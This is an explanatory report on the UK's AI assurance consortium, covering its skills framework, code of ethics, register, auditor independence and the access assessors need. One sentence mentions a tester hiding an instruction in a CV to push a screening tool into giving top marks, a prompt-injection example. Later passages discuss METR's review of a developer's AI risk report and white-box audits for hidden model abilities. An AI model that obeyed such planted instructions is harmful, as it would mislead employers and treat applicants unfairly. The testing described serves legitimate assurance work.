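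BCS has not said on the consortium's page whether members must declare their interests or withdraw from decisions that affect their income. Without published rules, the best evidence of whether those interests shaped the consortium's work will be its recommendations, due by June 2027. If the consortium recommends letting several bodies compete to run the register and recognising certificates from BCS's rivals, the worry about BCS's dual role will look exaggerated.

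### The abolition of DSIT

In July 2026, six weeks after the consortium's launch, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, the department that had convened it. Rishi Sunak had created DSIT in 2023. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists where its responsibilities moved. AI strategy, the AI Security Institute and responsibility for AI in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The culture department took over online safety and the Government Digital Service.

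Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister who had announced the consortium, was promoted on 20 July to Minister of State for AI, a job shared between the Cabinet Office and BIST, with the right to attend cabinet. Lord Vallance, who had just left as science minister, later became chair of a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, as the government announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

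In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Heloise Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT a mistake. She argued that the department had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up, and that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. She also pointed out that the AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments and that the Government Digital Service is in neither. The government answered that technology is the foundation of all industry and public services, so its functions belong in the departments where they can do most for growth.

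BCS was more positive, though it had something to lose. Bill Mitchell, a BCS fellow, welcomed a cabinet-level AI minister as "overdue recognition" of the technology's importance. He also warned of disruption to AI governance and asked for a government-wide focus on professionalising AI assurance. Claire Penketh, BCS's head of policy development, quoted Mitchell in her article on the reshuffle and wrote that BCS was "awaiting official confirmation" of where the consortium would sit.

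Penketh also wrote that the consortium was launching "this week", although DSIT had launched it on 8 June. Her article covers changes made on and after 20 July, and BCS's *Government policy* page lists the launch announcement as older than her article. She may have meant the start of the group's work, or a new web page about it, since BCS's current page refers back to the minister's announcement "in June this year". She may also have made a mistake. BCS does not seem to have explained the remark, and there is no sign of a second official launch.

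### Who sponsors it now

No public document appears to name the consortium's new sponsor, but it is most likely BIST. In October 2025 Ian Murray, then a DSIT minister, told Parliament that the department's AI Opportunities Unit was responsible for work on AI assurance across the economy, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The government profile *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists "AI innovation and economy-wide adoption" among Narayan's BIST responsibilities, and AI strategy, the AI Security Institute and public sector adoption among his Cabinet Office responsibilities. Neither list mentions assurance, but a scheme to help businesses trust AI fits better with the BIST responsibilities.

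The consortium's partners have not clarified this. Two months after DSIT was abolished, techUK advertised a 28 September meeting to review progress on the roadmap and still described the consortium as "supported by DSIT". BCS's page still includes instructions for sending questions to DSIT.

The work seems to have continued despite the uncertainty. In the same notice, techUK said the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information access were all under way. The consortium has also kept the minister who launched it, because Narayan is responsible for AI in both of the likely departments.

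The consortium will soon need a government department to make decisions about its work. BCS describes the planned code as "government-backed", so officials will have to decide whether to back it. DSIT had also promised to consider paying for more training once the skills framework was ready, and to look for ways to put the guidelines on information access into practice. Its successor, BIST, will have to decide whether to keep those promises, and whether the consortium should continue after its first year ends in June 2027. BIST may not be able to do all of this alone. If ministers wanted government departments to hire registered assessors, for example, they would probably need help from the Cabinet Office, which now leads on the civil service's use of AI.

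## The skills and competencies framework

One of the consortium's working groups is writing the skills framework, and BCS has published the group's instructions. The group is to define what people must know and be able to do to practise AI assurance. It is also to consider existing frameworks in cyber security, data science and internal audit, and how people could move into assurance from other fields.

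No draft of the framework appears to be public. techUK's *Supporting the DSIT Trusted Third Party Assurance Roadmap* announced a workshop on it for May 2026, the month before the consortium's launch. techUK also planned a session at its 28 September review event to test the "emerging" framework against practitioners' experience. The wording suggests that some version existed, but neither techUK nor BCS seems to have reported what the practitioners thought. For now, the best guide to the framework's likely contents is the material the consortium can draw on.

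### How a competency framework works

A competency framework describes a line of work in enough detail for employers to recruit for it and colleges to teach it. It first defines the roles, such as the person who tests a CV-screening tool for bias. It then lists the skills each role needs and divides them into levels, so that a trainee does not have to meet the same requirements as a lead auditor. It must also state what evidence shows that someone has reached a level, such as an exam or a supervised audit. Comparing these requirements with existing courses then shows which new courses to fund, for example when plenty of courses teach people to measure bias but none teaches them to explain the results to a client.

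The Skills Framework for the Information Age (SFIA) is an international framework for digital jobs. It separates skills, meaning the tasks a person performs, from seven levels of responsibility and from the knowledge a role requires. BCS names SFIA as a source for the consortium's working group on international compatibility, whose recommendations will also cover the consortium's skills and competencies framework.

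SFIA's entry for *Audit*, for example, defines auditing as an independent, risk-based assessment of an organisation's processes, controls and compliance, and describes the work at levels 2 to 7. The right-hand column below applies each level to the CV-screening tool.

| Level | What the auditor does | A possible task in the CV-screening case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Helps to collect evidence under supervision and keeps records | Files the supplier's test reports and notes who sent them |
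| 3 | Carries out audit work to agreed standards | Runs pairs of CVs through the tool, following a written procedure |
| 4 | Helps to plan audits, finds the root cause of problems and writes reports | Traces low scores for people with career gaps to the training data |
| 5 | Chooses the methods and presents findings to management | Decides that paired CVs are not enough and asks for more data |
| 6 | Leads complex audits, brings in specialists and authorises formal reports | Signs the report and resists pressure to soften it |
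| 7 | Directs an organisation's whole audit function | Decides which AI systems to audit this year |

SFIA's entry on audit is general enough to apply equally to a payroll system. Its separate guidance on AI suggests that auditors should be able to trace data and models from end to end, know how AI systems realistically fail, and question the evidence they receive. The guidance covers most of what an AI assessor would have to study in just those few phrases, so the consortium will need to write the detail itself.

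It will also have to decide what counts as evidence, because the Audit entry does not specify any. An experienced auditor's best evidence may be reports that clients want to keep confidential, so a simulated audit might work better than a portfolio. SFIA lists judging people against a framework as a separate skill, called "competency assessment". The first people to judge AI assessors will need both this skill and knowledge of AI assurance, but they cannot already have passed the assessment themselves.

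SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for AI Assurance / AI Governance Role Archetypes* describes roles for people who build and run AI systems, oversee the risks, help staff adapt to AI, or work as independent auditors. Roles in building and running systems start at level 1, but the independent AI auditor starts at level 4. A graduate could therefore learn general auditing at level 2 and find no junior role in auditing AI. The government wants the new profession to have a clear way in, so the consortium would have to add one.

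At an event reported in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), BCS's head of policy, Dan Howl, recommended SFIA as regularly updated and led by industry. BCS knows SFIA well and has a stake in it, because it runs SFIAplus, its own skills programme based on the framework.

### What researchers found about AI auditors

DSIT worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to find out what skills AI auditors need. They chose auditing to illustrate the range of skills that AI assurance might require. The UK government's roadmap summarises the findings but does not describe the method or give the number of participants, so it is hard to tell how widely the findings apply. The roadmap also mentions a roundtable with assurance providers on auditing skills, but does not specify whether it was part of the study.

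According to the summary, every AI auditor needs to know about risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical requirements, and the client's sector. Auditors have to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. The study found that governance auditors, who examine how an organisation manages its AI, rely more on leadership and strategy, while technical assessors, who examine the system itself, need a deeper understanding of complex AI.

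The researchers found the necessary skills spread across Britain's occupational standards, the official descriptions of what particular jobs require. But none of these standards mentions AI assurance or specifies which combination of skills an assessor should have. Assurance firms train their own staff partly because courses are costly and often of little practical use.

Gareth James, a partner at the accountancy firm EY, told the ICAEW event that assessors should at least have used AI systems and been involved in building them. EY lets staff try out AI on the firm's own systems before offering it to clients, and awards internal badges from bronze to platinum. An assurance firm with three employees could hardly do the same. Customers also can't easily compare EY's platinum badge with another firm's training. A shared framework could make that comparison easier, even without an exam.

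Two other projects support parts of the Turing study. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology interviewed 15 professionals and experts in assurance, model evaluation, standards and training. They agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each assessors need and how to apply it. The two organisations recommended modular certification with a track for each specialism. For example, assessors of CV-screening tools and assessors of medical software could take the same foundation course, then study employment law and patient safety respectively.

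techUK's *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025) draws on published research and discussions with practitioners to describe people who look after AI ethics and governance inside organisations. It found no agreed definition of their role, no structured career path and no standard training. Many came from philosophy, law or the social sciences, and techUK thought their main value often lay in bringing experts together, for which a basic grasp of the technology might be enough.

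The role of "responsible AI practitioner" is a poor template for a technical assessor, who has to run the tests. An assessor also has to be independent, so someone who helped an employer choose safeguards for its CV-screening tool should not later audit them. techUK warned that the practitioner title was becoming a catch-all and asked professional bodies to separate ethics, audit and compliance work.

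### Two assessors for one CV-screening tool

The split between technical and governance roles is easier to see in a single audit. An employer asking whether its CV-screening tool is fair would need answers that depend on different kinds of knowledge:

| Question | What the technical assessor has to know | What the governance assessor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool treat groups differently? | Which measures of bias suit the case, and how many CVs a reliable test needs | Which differences could amount to unlawful discrimination |
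| Do the supplier's results apply to this employer? | Whether the test data resemble the employer's applicants | Whether recruiters use the tool in the way the supplier tested it |
| Does a person really make the decision? | How to find out from the records how often recruiters overrule the scores | What data protection law requires, and whether recruiters have the time and authority to disagree |
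| What happens after an update? | How to detect a change in the scores | Who must approve the update, and whether the contract requires a new bias audit |

The supplier's test results are especially easy to misread. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) points out that buyers need to know the conditions of a test, how uncertain the results are and how far they apply to the buyer's own setting. Each of these can involve both assessors. For example, the technical assessor might confirm that the tool was accurate on the supplier's data, while the governance assessor finds that recruiters use it to reject applicants automatically, although the supplier tested it only as an aid to human readers.

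The two assessors can also interpret the same result differently. Suppose the tool has shortlisted 6 of the 30 applicants who declared a disability (20%) and 300 of the 1,000 others (30%). The technical assessor would notice that, with only 30 people in the first group, the tool's underlying rate for disabled applicants could be anywhere from about 10% to 37% (a 95% confidence interval), so the test is inconclusive. The governance assessor would know that this does not settle the employer's legal position, because under the Equality Act an employer may have to make reasonable adjustments for an applicant it knows to be disabled, whatever the figures for the whole group.

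Few people could do both the technical and non-technical work of AI assurance well. Learning to test complex models usually takes years of study and practice, and so does learning to apply discrimination law or question a board of directors. People with the technical skills are especially hard to find. In the UK government's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025 report*, 57% of businesses reported a gap in technical skills and 30% a gap in non-technical ones. The survey covered AI work in general, but assurance firms presumably compete with developers for the same data scientists.

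Cari Miller, who heads AI governance and research at the American Center for Inclusive Change, called AI assurance a "team sport" at the ICAEW event. She said that someone who tests performance has to be a data scientist, while an organisational psychologist might suit the governance work. If she is right, almost nobody will meet a framework that requires every assessor to master everything. Separate tracks are more realistic, but team members still have to understand one another. A governance assessor who does not know what "inconclusive" means might tell the employer that the tool has passed. The framework should therefore set a minimum that each assessor must know about the other's work, and any future register would have to show which role a person is qualified for.

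### What existing qualifications leave out

Many future assessors will already have a qualification in a related field. Courses vary, but each field has typical gaps.

Internal auditors know how to plan an audit, weigh evidence and report findings that may be unwelcome. The job standard from Skills England, the government's skills agency, requires them to know what belongs in a conclusion, including any limits on what they examined. This knowledge would be valuable in a bias audit where the supplier had refused to share its training data. But internal auditors would usually need to learn how to test an AI model.

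A cyber security specialist might try to fool the CV-screening tool, perhaps by submitting a CV with a hidden instruction to give it top marks. Such an attack can reveal serious faults, but it does not show whether the tool is fair to honest applicants, and security training seldom covers employment law.

Data scientists can measure the tool's accuracy, compare groups and look for the cause of any difference, so they have the shortest route to the technical role. But they may have little experience of working independently of the people who built the tool, or of keeping records that another auditor could check.

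The IAPP's AI governance certificate covers risk, compliance and controls. It suits the governance role, and data protection professionals are a natural audience. An IAPP report cited by techUK found that 69% of them had taken on AI oversight. However, techUK lists the training at 13 hours, which is too short to teach anyone to carry out a technical test. The certificate also does not show that its holder has done an audit.

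Some courses are aimed more directly at assessors. techUK lists the firm BABL's 30-hour programme for AI and algorithm auditors and the engineering body IEEE's 28-hour course for assessors. BCS's certificate in the ethical build of AI takes 12 hours and is for people who design or develop software. British universities offer master's degrees in AI ethics lasting one to two years, though Miller said in 2025 that no university course existed for AI assurance itself.

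Even a good short course can teach only part of what a framework like SFIA describes. Someone might learn the main measures of bias in 30 hours, but choosing the methods for a complex audit is level 5 work, and people normally reach that level through experience. The consortium could state which parts of each role a course covers. An internal auditor could then take a module on testing models without repeating the basics of audit evidence, and a data scientist could do the reverse.

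The consortium will have to fit its framework among several others. In November 2023 the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework*, supported by DSIT, set out draft skills for employees who use AI at work. On 30 September 2026, two days after techUK's review event, the IAPP published its own framework. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* introduces it as a guide to the executives responsible for AI governance and the professionals who support them.

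Skills frameworks can be hard to match to one another. SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles*, which compares SFIA with a set of AI job profiles published in 2026, warns that SFIA's levels are not directly equivalent to those of the European e-Competence Framework. An employer who assumed that "level 4" meant the same in both could hire someone too junior.

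### Teaching a subject that keeps changing

The framework has to stay the same long enough for colleges to write courses and examiners to set fair tests, but AI systems and the methods for checking them can change within months. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks.

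Even a simple test can go out of date. Some older CV-screening tools always give the same CV the same score, so an assessor can test them by changing one detail and checking whether the score changes. A tool built on a large language model may score an identical CV differently each time, so the assessor has to repeat the test many times to separate the effect of the detail from random variation. If the employer switches to an AI agent that also looks up applicants online, the assessor has to examine more than the CV. A student who had memorised the original procedure would get a misleading result from the language model and miss much of what the agent does.

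One answer is to keep the framework general. SFIA's description of auditing is stable because it barely mentions technology, and its editors revise it through change requests. *#1379 add skill for Audit change request accepted* records the proposal to add auditing in version 8, and version 9 added level 2 for people starting out. But to test whether someone "determines appropriate methods of investigation", an examiner must still decide which methods are appropriate for a particular system.

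The consortium could divide the material by how quickly it goes out of date. The framework might require an assessor to choose a suitable test and explain its limits, requirements that should stay valid for years. A separate syllabus, revised perhaps twice a year, could cover how to test language models or agents. Colleges would have to update some of their teaching often but would not have to redesign whole courses.

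People who have already qualified are a harder problem. When SFIA publishes a new version, earlier assessments remain valid. This is convenient for employers and staff and does little harm in a job that changes slowly, but in AI assurance, someone who qualified in 2027 by auditing simple scoring tools could still use that credential to win work on AI agents in 2030.

Regular retesting would reduce that risk, but it costs money and takes time. techUK warned that expensive certification could shut out carers, disabled practitioners and people from poorer backgrounds, and the government wants a more diverse workforce. It would be cheaper to test experienced assessors only on the new parts of the syllabus and ask for evidence of recent work on the kind of system they want to audit.

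Someone also has to keep the syllabus up to date. BCS has not said who will do that after the consortium's first year.

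## The code of ethics and the register

An assessor with every skill in the framework may still soften a report to keep a client. The consortium's ethics working group is supposed to guard against that. BCS has asked it for a voluntary, government-backed code with standards for behaviour, independence and accountability, and for a way to show that people follow it. The group must also produce a registration process by June 2027.

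The UK government had left registration until after the first year, but BCS has brought it forward. The consortium has not yet chosen between registration and certification, so the ethics group could design a register that another working group advises against. It is also unclear who would run the register. The government defined professional registration as granted by "a regulated industry authority" but was not ready to create such an authority, so an existing body would probably have to run any early register under its own rules.

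As of early December 2026, no draft of the code or the registration process appears to be public. In her September speech, reported by O'Sullivan, Emma Logan of BCS said the consortium would "help build some of the foundations for this emerging profession", but she does not seem to have announced a draft.

Accountants have moved faster than the consortium, though on a smaller task. In June, the Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB) published a draft *Statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026). It restates accountants' existing duties when they develop, deploy or use AI, so it is not a code for people who assess other firms' systems. CCAB's *AI Hub* also offers six draft case studies and a survey after each document. The consortium could offer both with its own code, since a principle such as "be independent" gives little guidance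 without examples of how it applies in difficult cases.

### How a promise becomes a rule

A code of ethics has force only if people who break it can lose something. A voluntary body usually gets this power from a contract. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Regulation 3A* (IChemE, 2020) makes the code a term of membership, so it binds members wherever they work. BCS members also sign a code when they join. BCS (2022) expects its rules to be stricter than the general law and can expel members who break them.

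BCS already runs registers that the consortium could copy. Chartered IT Professional (CITP) is for experienced practitioners and Registered IT Technician (RITTech) is for more junior ones. BCS says that CITP now recognises AI expertise, but by that BCS means the ability to build and work with AI responsibly, which is different from independently assessing someone else's system.

To become a CITP, an applicant submits evidence of work at SFIA level 5 or above and names a supporter who can vouch for it. A trained volunteer assessor then reviews the application, and a panel checks the assessor's recommendation. RITTech starts at level 3 and costs £25 a year, according to BCS. Applicants who hold an accredited qualification only need to have it verified.

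The supporter can be an employer, a colleague or a client, although BCS's *Chartered IT Professional (CITP)* adds that this person must have signed up to a professional code. Clients are often good judges of ordinary IT work, but an AI auditor's client might be the developer of a CV-screening tool that has just received a clean report. A lenient auditor could easily find clients to vouch for them. It would be safer for the register to have an outsider re-examine one of the applicant's past audits.

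A popular register can also strain the people who run it. BCS's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to August 2025 describes a "surge" in applications for fellowship, its senior grade of membership. BCS set up a temporary panel to sort them. A government-backed register of AI assessors could attract a similar rush while few people are qualified to judge the applications.

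Once members are admitted, BCS tells them to avoid conflicts of interest with their "relevant authority", normally an employer or client, and to disclose to it any that are likely to arise. This works for a consultant who owns shares in a supplier they want to recommend. An independent assessor's interests, though, are more likely to be too close to the client's. If an auditor earns half their income from the developer of the CV-screening tool, the developer probably knows that already, but the employer reading the audit report needs to be told.

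Other parts of BCS's code would also need changes. Members must not withhold information about how a product performs unless they are under a lawful duty of confidentiality. A developer could put such a duty in the auditor's contract and then keep a bad result from its customers. If a client's instructions conflict with a member's professional judgement, the member has to point out the likely risks and consequences. An assessor needs a firmer rule, such as a duty to refuse to sign a misleading report. But BCS already asks members to respect the legitimate rights of anyone their work might affect, even people who don't know about it, and that would cover job applicants.

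Members must also keep training, and CITP holders must periodically show that they are still competent. They do this every three years according to a BCS brochure, but the certificate lasts five years according to the BCS page on CITP, and either is a long time in AI assurance.

Professional bodies usually learn about breaches of their codes through complaints. BCS members must immediately report any breach by another member. BCS's *Dealing with a breach of the code* gives outsiders a customer services email address but does not explain what happens next. IChemE is more specific about investigations. Its trustees must look into every alleged breach, nobody is liable until found so, and the outcome must match the seriousness of the offence.

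The system depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. A rejected job applicant will rarely know that the CV-screening tool had an auditor, let alone who it was. The developer has little reason to complain about a clean report. The employer might complain, but it relied on the audit because it could not judge the tool itself, so it may not notice a problem.

The Royal Institute of British Architects' *Disciplinary procedures* (2019) provide for a private caution, a public reprimand, suspension or expulsion after an investigation. A private caution may be enough for an auditor who kept untidy records, but it would not warn future clients about one who had hidden evidence of bias.

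It is hard to tell how often BCS uses its powers. It had 69,691 members in August 2025, about a fifth of them students, but the trustees' report for that year does not give the number of people with CITP or RITTech, or the number of complaints, investigations or expulsions. BCS does not appear to publish these figures elsewhere. Even if it did, a low number of expulsions could mean either that members behave well or that nobody reports misconduct. BCS has set up a working group to review its code. The consortium could require any future register to publish such figures from the start.

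### What an expelled member loses

British architects have a voluntary body, RIBA, and a legal regulator, the Architects Registration Board (ARB). ARB has statutory powers to set standards and act against architects who fall short of them, as its *Consultation on the Architects Code of Conduct and Practice Analysis Report* explains. Someone expelled from RIBA can still work as an architect, but someone struck off by ARB can no longer use the title "architect" in business. They may still design buildings, because the law protects only the title.

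No law protects the title "AI auditor", so an assessor expelled from the planned register would lose their entry and any letters after their name, but could continue to sell bias audits.

The cost of expulsion would depend on how many clients insist on registration. Suppose an auditor earns £100,000 a year, a tenth of it from clients who require a registered assessor, and a developer offers £20,000 of extra work in return for a soft report. Expulsion would cost the auditor about £10,000 a year, so with a 10% chance of being caught, the expected loss is only £1,000 for each year of lost work. If nine-tenths of the income depended on registration, the expected loss would be £9,000 a year, and it would still take more than two years of lost work to outweigh the offer. These numbers are invented, and most people have reasons besides money to be honest, but the example illustrates why a register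 needs both a good chance of catching offenders and clients who care about registration.

Expulsion should also be visible to clients. Members choose whether to appear on the BCS Register of Technology Professionals, and BCS warns that someone missing from it may still hold membership or a registration. An employer who does not find an auditor there cannot tell whether BCS expelled them, they never joined, or they chose not to be listed. A register of AI assessors would be more useful if it listed everyone and kept a public record of removals.

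BCS promotes its register with a survey finding that 75% of people would trust an IT professional more if that person were on a public register and accountable to a code. According to the Engineering Council, YouGov surveyed more than 2,000 British adults. The survey is decent evidence that people like the idea, but it didn't test whether they would check the register or whether registered professionals behave better.

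### What accountants mean by independence

When the roadmap came out, Esther Mallowah of the accountancy body ICAEW welcomed its attention to the independence, competence and ethics of AI assurance providers, and said these matched the fundamental principles in ICAEW's code. ICAEW bases that code on the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' code. The ICAEW code is a better model for AI assessors than BCS's because much of it deals with people who report on a client to somebody else.

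Accountants distinguish independence of mind, which means reaching a judgement without improper influence, from independence in appearance, which means that a reasonable and informed outsider would not suspect such influence. An honest auditor can therefore still break the rules by taking on a job that looks compromised. Before accepting work, accountants have to look for threats to their independence. If they find any, they must remove them, reduce them to an acceptable level or turn the job down. The code groups the threats into five types, which fit the CV-screening case well:

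| Threat | How it could arise in an audit of the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | The developer provides a third of the audit firm's income |
| Self-review | The auditor has to check a bias control that a colleague designed |
| Advocacy | The audit firm has recommended the tool to employers |
| Familiarity | The auditor has worked with the same development team for years |
| Intimidation | The developer threatens to hire a rival unless the auditor softens the report |

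The international code also covers assurance work other than financial audits. It forbids fees that depend on the result, so an accountant could not agree to be paid only if the tool passed. Auditors of listed companies and other public-interest organisations face extra requirements when one client provides more than 15% of the firm's fees two years running. For other assurance work, the code warns against depending on one client but sets no fixed percentage.

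A 15% limit would be hard on small AI assurance firms. A firm with six clients that each pay the same would get almost 17% of its income from each and break the limit with all of them. For now it may be more practical to require assessors to state in each report roughly what share of their income comes from the client, so that readers can decide how much it concerns them.

The accountants' code also works in a very different setting, because British law requires large companies to have their accounts audited by registered auditors, and regulators can inspect the auditors' files and fine them. Audits still sometimes fail. In 2023 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in 2018. Even under this system, companies normally choose and pay their auditors.

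### When the assessed firm pays

An experiment in India tested what happens when someone other than the audited factory chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked for two years with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state where some polluting factories had to hire a private firm each year to measure their emissions. The results went to the regulator.

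Gujarat already had the kind of safeguards a profession might adopt. Auditors needed certification from the regulator and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

The researchers took 473 factories and randomly selected about half for a new system, while the rest carried on as before. Under the new system:

- The regulator assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
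- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the factory.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Emissions from the factories they audited also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters made cuts.

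Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their knowledge and professional duties were the same under both, so the difference must have come from the systems themselves.

This is discouraging for a code that changes only the auditor's duties. The Gujarat auditors were already supposed to report accurately, and many did not while the factories were paying them. If the developer of the CV-screening tool can still choose its auditor and decide whether to rehire them, a new promise to be independent may not change much.

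However, the researchers did not test a code of ethics. They also introduced several changes together, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying auditors. The repeat measurements may have caused most of the improvement. That would be good news for the consortium, which has no power to take over paying auditors but could recommend repeat checks as a condition of registration.

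The comparison also depends on who wants the audit. Factories in Gujarat had to buy audits and had little reason to want accurate ones. A developer that wants a clean report to show customers is in a similar position. An employer that commissions its own audit has more reason to want an accurate one, so a code might work better with such clients.

Pollution is also easier to check than bias. Two technicians who measure the same chimney properly should get similar results, while two honest auditors can disagree about whether a CV-screening tool is fair. This makes comparisons with Gujarat less certain, but it doesn't make the problem smaller. An AI auditor who wants to please a client may not have to invent a number, because they can choose the measure of bias that gives the most flattering result.

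Finally, Gujarat had a regulator that could assign auditors and collect the fees, while Britain's voluntary market for AI assurance has nobody in that role. A large buyer could imitate part of the system by choosing the auditor itself and charging the supplier for the work, but a small employer buying one CV-screening tool would struggle to get a supplier to agree to this.

### How others could enforce the code

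Defenders of a voluntary code can reply that the profession does not have to enforce it alone. A code sets out what people should expect from an assessor, so buyers, insurers and courts can hold assessors to it.

Buyers can enforce the code most directly. An employer buying a CV-screening tool could require in its contract with the supplier that a registered assessor audit the tool, follow the code and disclose any other work for the developer. A breach of the code would then also breach the contract, and the employer might be able to claim compensation or cancel the purchase. If enough buyers did this, assessors expelled from the register would lose work.

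Insurers could add to the pressure on assessors to join the register and stay on it, because assessors may want cover against claims from clients. BCS already tells members to consider whether they need such insurance and to hold it where necessary. An insurer could charge more to an assessor who is not on the register, or refuse to cover one who has been expelled. There is no sign yet that insurers plan to do so, and they would need some evidence that registered assessors face fewer claims.

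Courts could use the code as evidence. In a negligence case, an English court asks what a reasonably competent professional would have done. An AI auditor can currently argue that the field has no agreed practice. That argument would be harder to make if a government-backed code required auditors to state the limits of their tests and the defendant had not done so.

But the person harmed may not be able to sue. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords decided a company's auditors did not owe a duty of care to investors who relied on its published accounts to buy shares. An employer that relies on an audit commissioned by the developer could face a similar obstacle, unless the auditor knew the employer would use the report and for what purpose. The consortium could reduce the uncertainty by requiring auditors to state in each report who may rely on it and for what.

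A code might also help assessors who are under pressure from their own managers. In a 2023 survey by BCS, 19% of the 1,304 members who replied said they had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year. Of those who answered a question about their employer's support, 41% had received none. Of those unsupported members, 13%, probably little more than a dozen people, reported threats of dismissal, disciplinary action or leaving their job. Members who had faced a challenge may also have been more likely to reply. Still, if an employer needs registered staff, an assessor who can say "I would lose my registration" has a better argument than one who can appeal only to conscience.

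Like the complaints system, all these forms of enforcement work only if someone finds out that an audit was bad. Independent technicians discovered the false readings in Gujarat by repeating the measurements. The consortium could recommend a similar check, requiring registered assessors to keep their test records and letting inspectors re-run a random sample of audits.

Inspections would cost money, and the fees would probably come from the assessors themselves. The body running the register would then depend on income from people it might have to expel, which is uncomfortably similar to an auditor's dependence on clients. BCS, a likely candidate to run it, ran a deficit of £2.2 million in the year to August 2025. Inspectors would also need much the same access to the CV-screening tool as the original auditor had. The developer would have to agree to that before the audit began, and many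 developers are reluctant to give access to even one outsider.

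## What assessors need to see

Even a skilled and honest assessor can miss a fault in a part of the system they weren't allowed to examine. BCS has asked one of the consortium's working groups to map the information that each type of AI assurance requires, identify what stops assessors from getting it, and help prepare guidelines for firms that commission assurance. Only the information requirements are due by June 2027, so the guidelines may come later. As of early December 2026, no draft of the map appears to be public.

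Without a published list of the access each type of audit normally requires, auditors and developers have to negotiate access at the start of every audit without knowing what is normal. If the consortium published one, the developer of the CV-screening tool could check that a bias audit normally requires the ability to run test CVs but not a copy of the source code. The auditor could point to the same list if the developer refused to allow the tests.

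techUK describes the map as covering what assurance providers need "from their clients", but the client does not always have it. When an employer commissions an audit of the CV-screening tool, the developer has most of the information and may have no contract with the auditor. The map would be more useful if it also listed what a buyer should obtain from its supplier.

### The five kinds of information

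The UK government's roadmap lists five kinds of information that an assessor may need, beginning with the system's requirements, which define what it is for. Suppose the developer built the CV-screening tool for graduate office jobs and an employer uses it to hire warehouse managers. The scores may be poor even though the tool does what its developer intended. An assessor who has not read the requirements could mistake this for a fault in the tool.

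Inputs and outputs include the CVs the developer used for training and the scores the tool produces. To look for bias, the assessor also needs to know which groups each applicant belongs to. CVs rarely state ethnicity or disability, so the developer cannot supply this information, and it usually has to come from the employer's equality monitoring forms.

The algorithm is the method the tool used to learn from the training data, and the parameters are the numbers it learned. Developers guard the parameters closely because someone with a copy might be able to run the tool without paying for it.

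Oversight and change management covers how the developer monitors, repairs and updates the tool. If an auditor tests version 4.1 in March and the developer releases version 4.2 in April, the employer needs the record of changes to judge whether the March results still apply.

Finally, governance documents describe who manages the system and how. They might name the person who approved the CV-screening tool for sale and explain what happens when an applicant complains. These documents seldom contain valuable trade secrets, but they can embarrass the developer. For example, they might show that the developer ignored a complaint for six months, which a rejected applicant's lawyer could use as evidence.

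### What assessors can find at each level of access

Outside the few fields where the law requires audits, assessors see only what the firm agrees to show them. The lowest level of access is documents alone, which can be enough to expose a weak argument. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Working from the report and some unpublished material, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, that the survey was too small to provide much evidence about the overall risk, and that the company had overlooked how far AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

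METR decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A document review can reveal that a developer's argument is weak, but someone usually has to test the system to find out whether the conclusion is right. The reviewer also depends on complete records. If the CV-screening tool's developer ran a bias test, disliked the result and deleted it, the remaining papers might look satisfactory.

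With black-box access, an assessor can submit queries and see the answers, so they no longer have to take the developer's word for how the tool behaves. Submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap can reveal an undocumented penalty for such gaps. But random queries can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects one CV in 1,000, an assessor who submits 300 random CVs has a 74% chance of missing it. They would need to submit about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it.

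Queries also reveal little about causes. The penalty for career gaps might come from past hiring decisions in the training data or from a rule that a programmer added, and each would need a different fix. The auditor also cannot be sure that the version they tested is the one on sale.

White-box access, which includes the parameters, makes the search less dependent on luck. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) explained that an assessor with this access can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, study the model's internal workings, or train it a little further to see whether a harmful ability is hidden or absent. They also recommended "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They based their argument on a review of technical methods and did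 not compare similar teams of auditors with different access, so it is hard to say how many more faults each level would uncover in practice.

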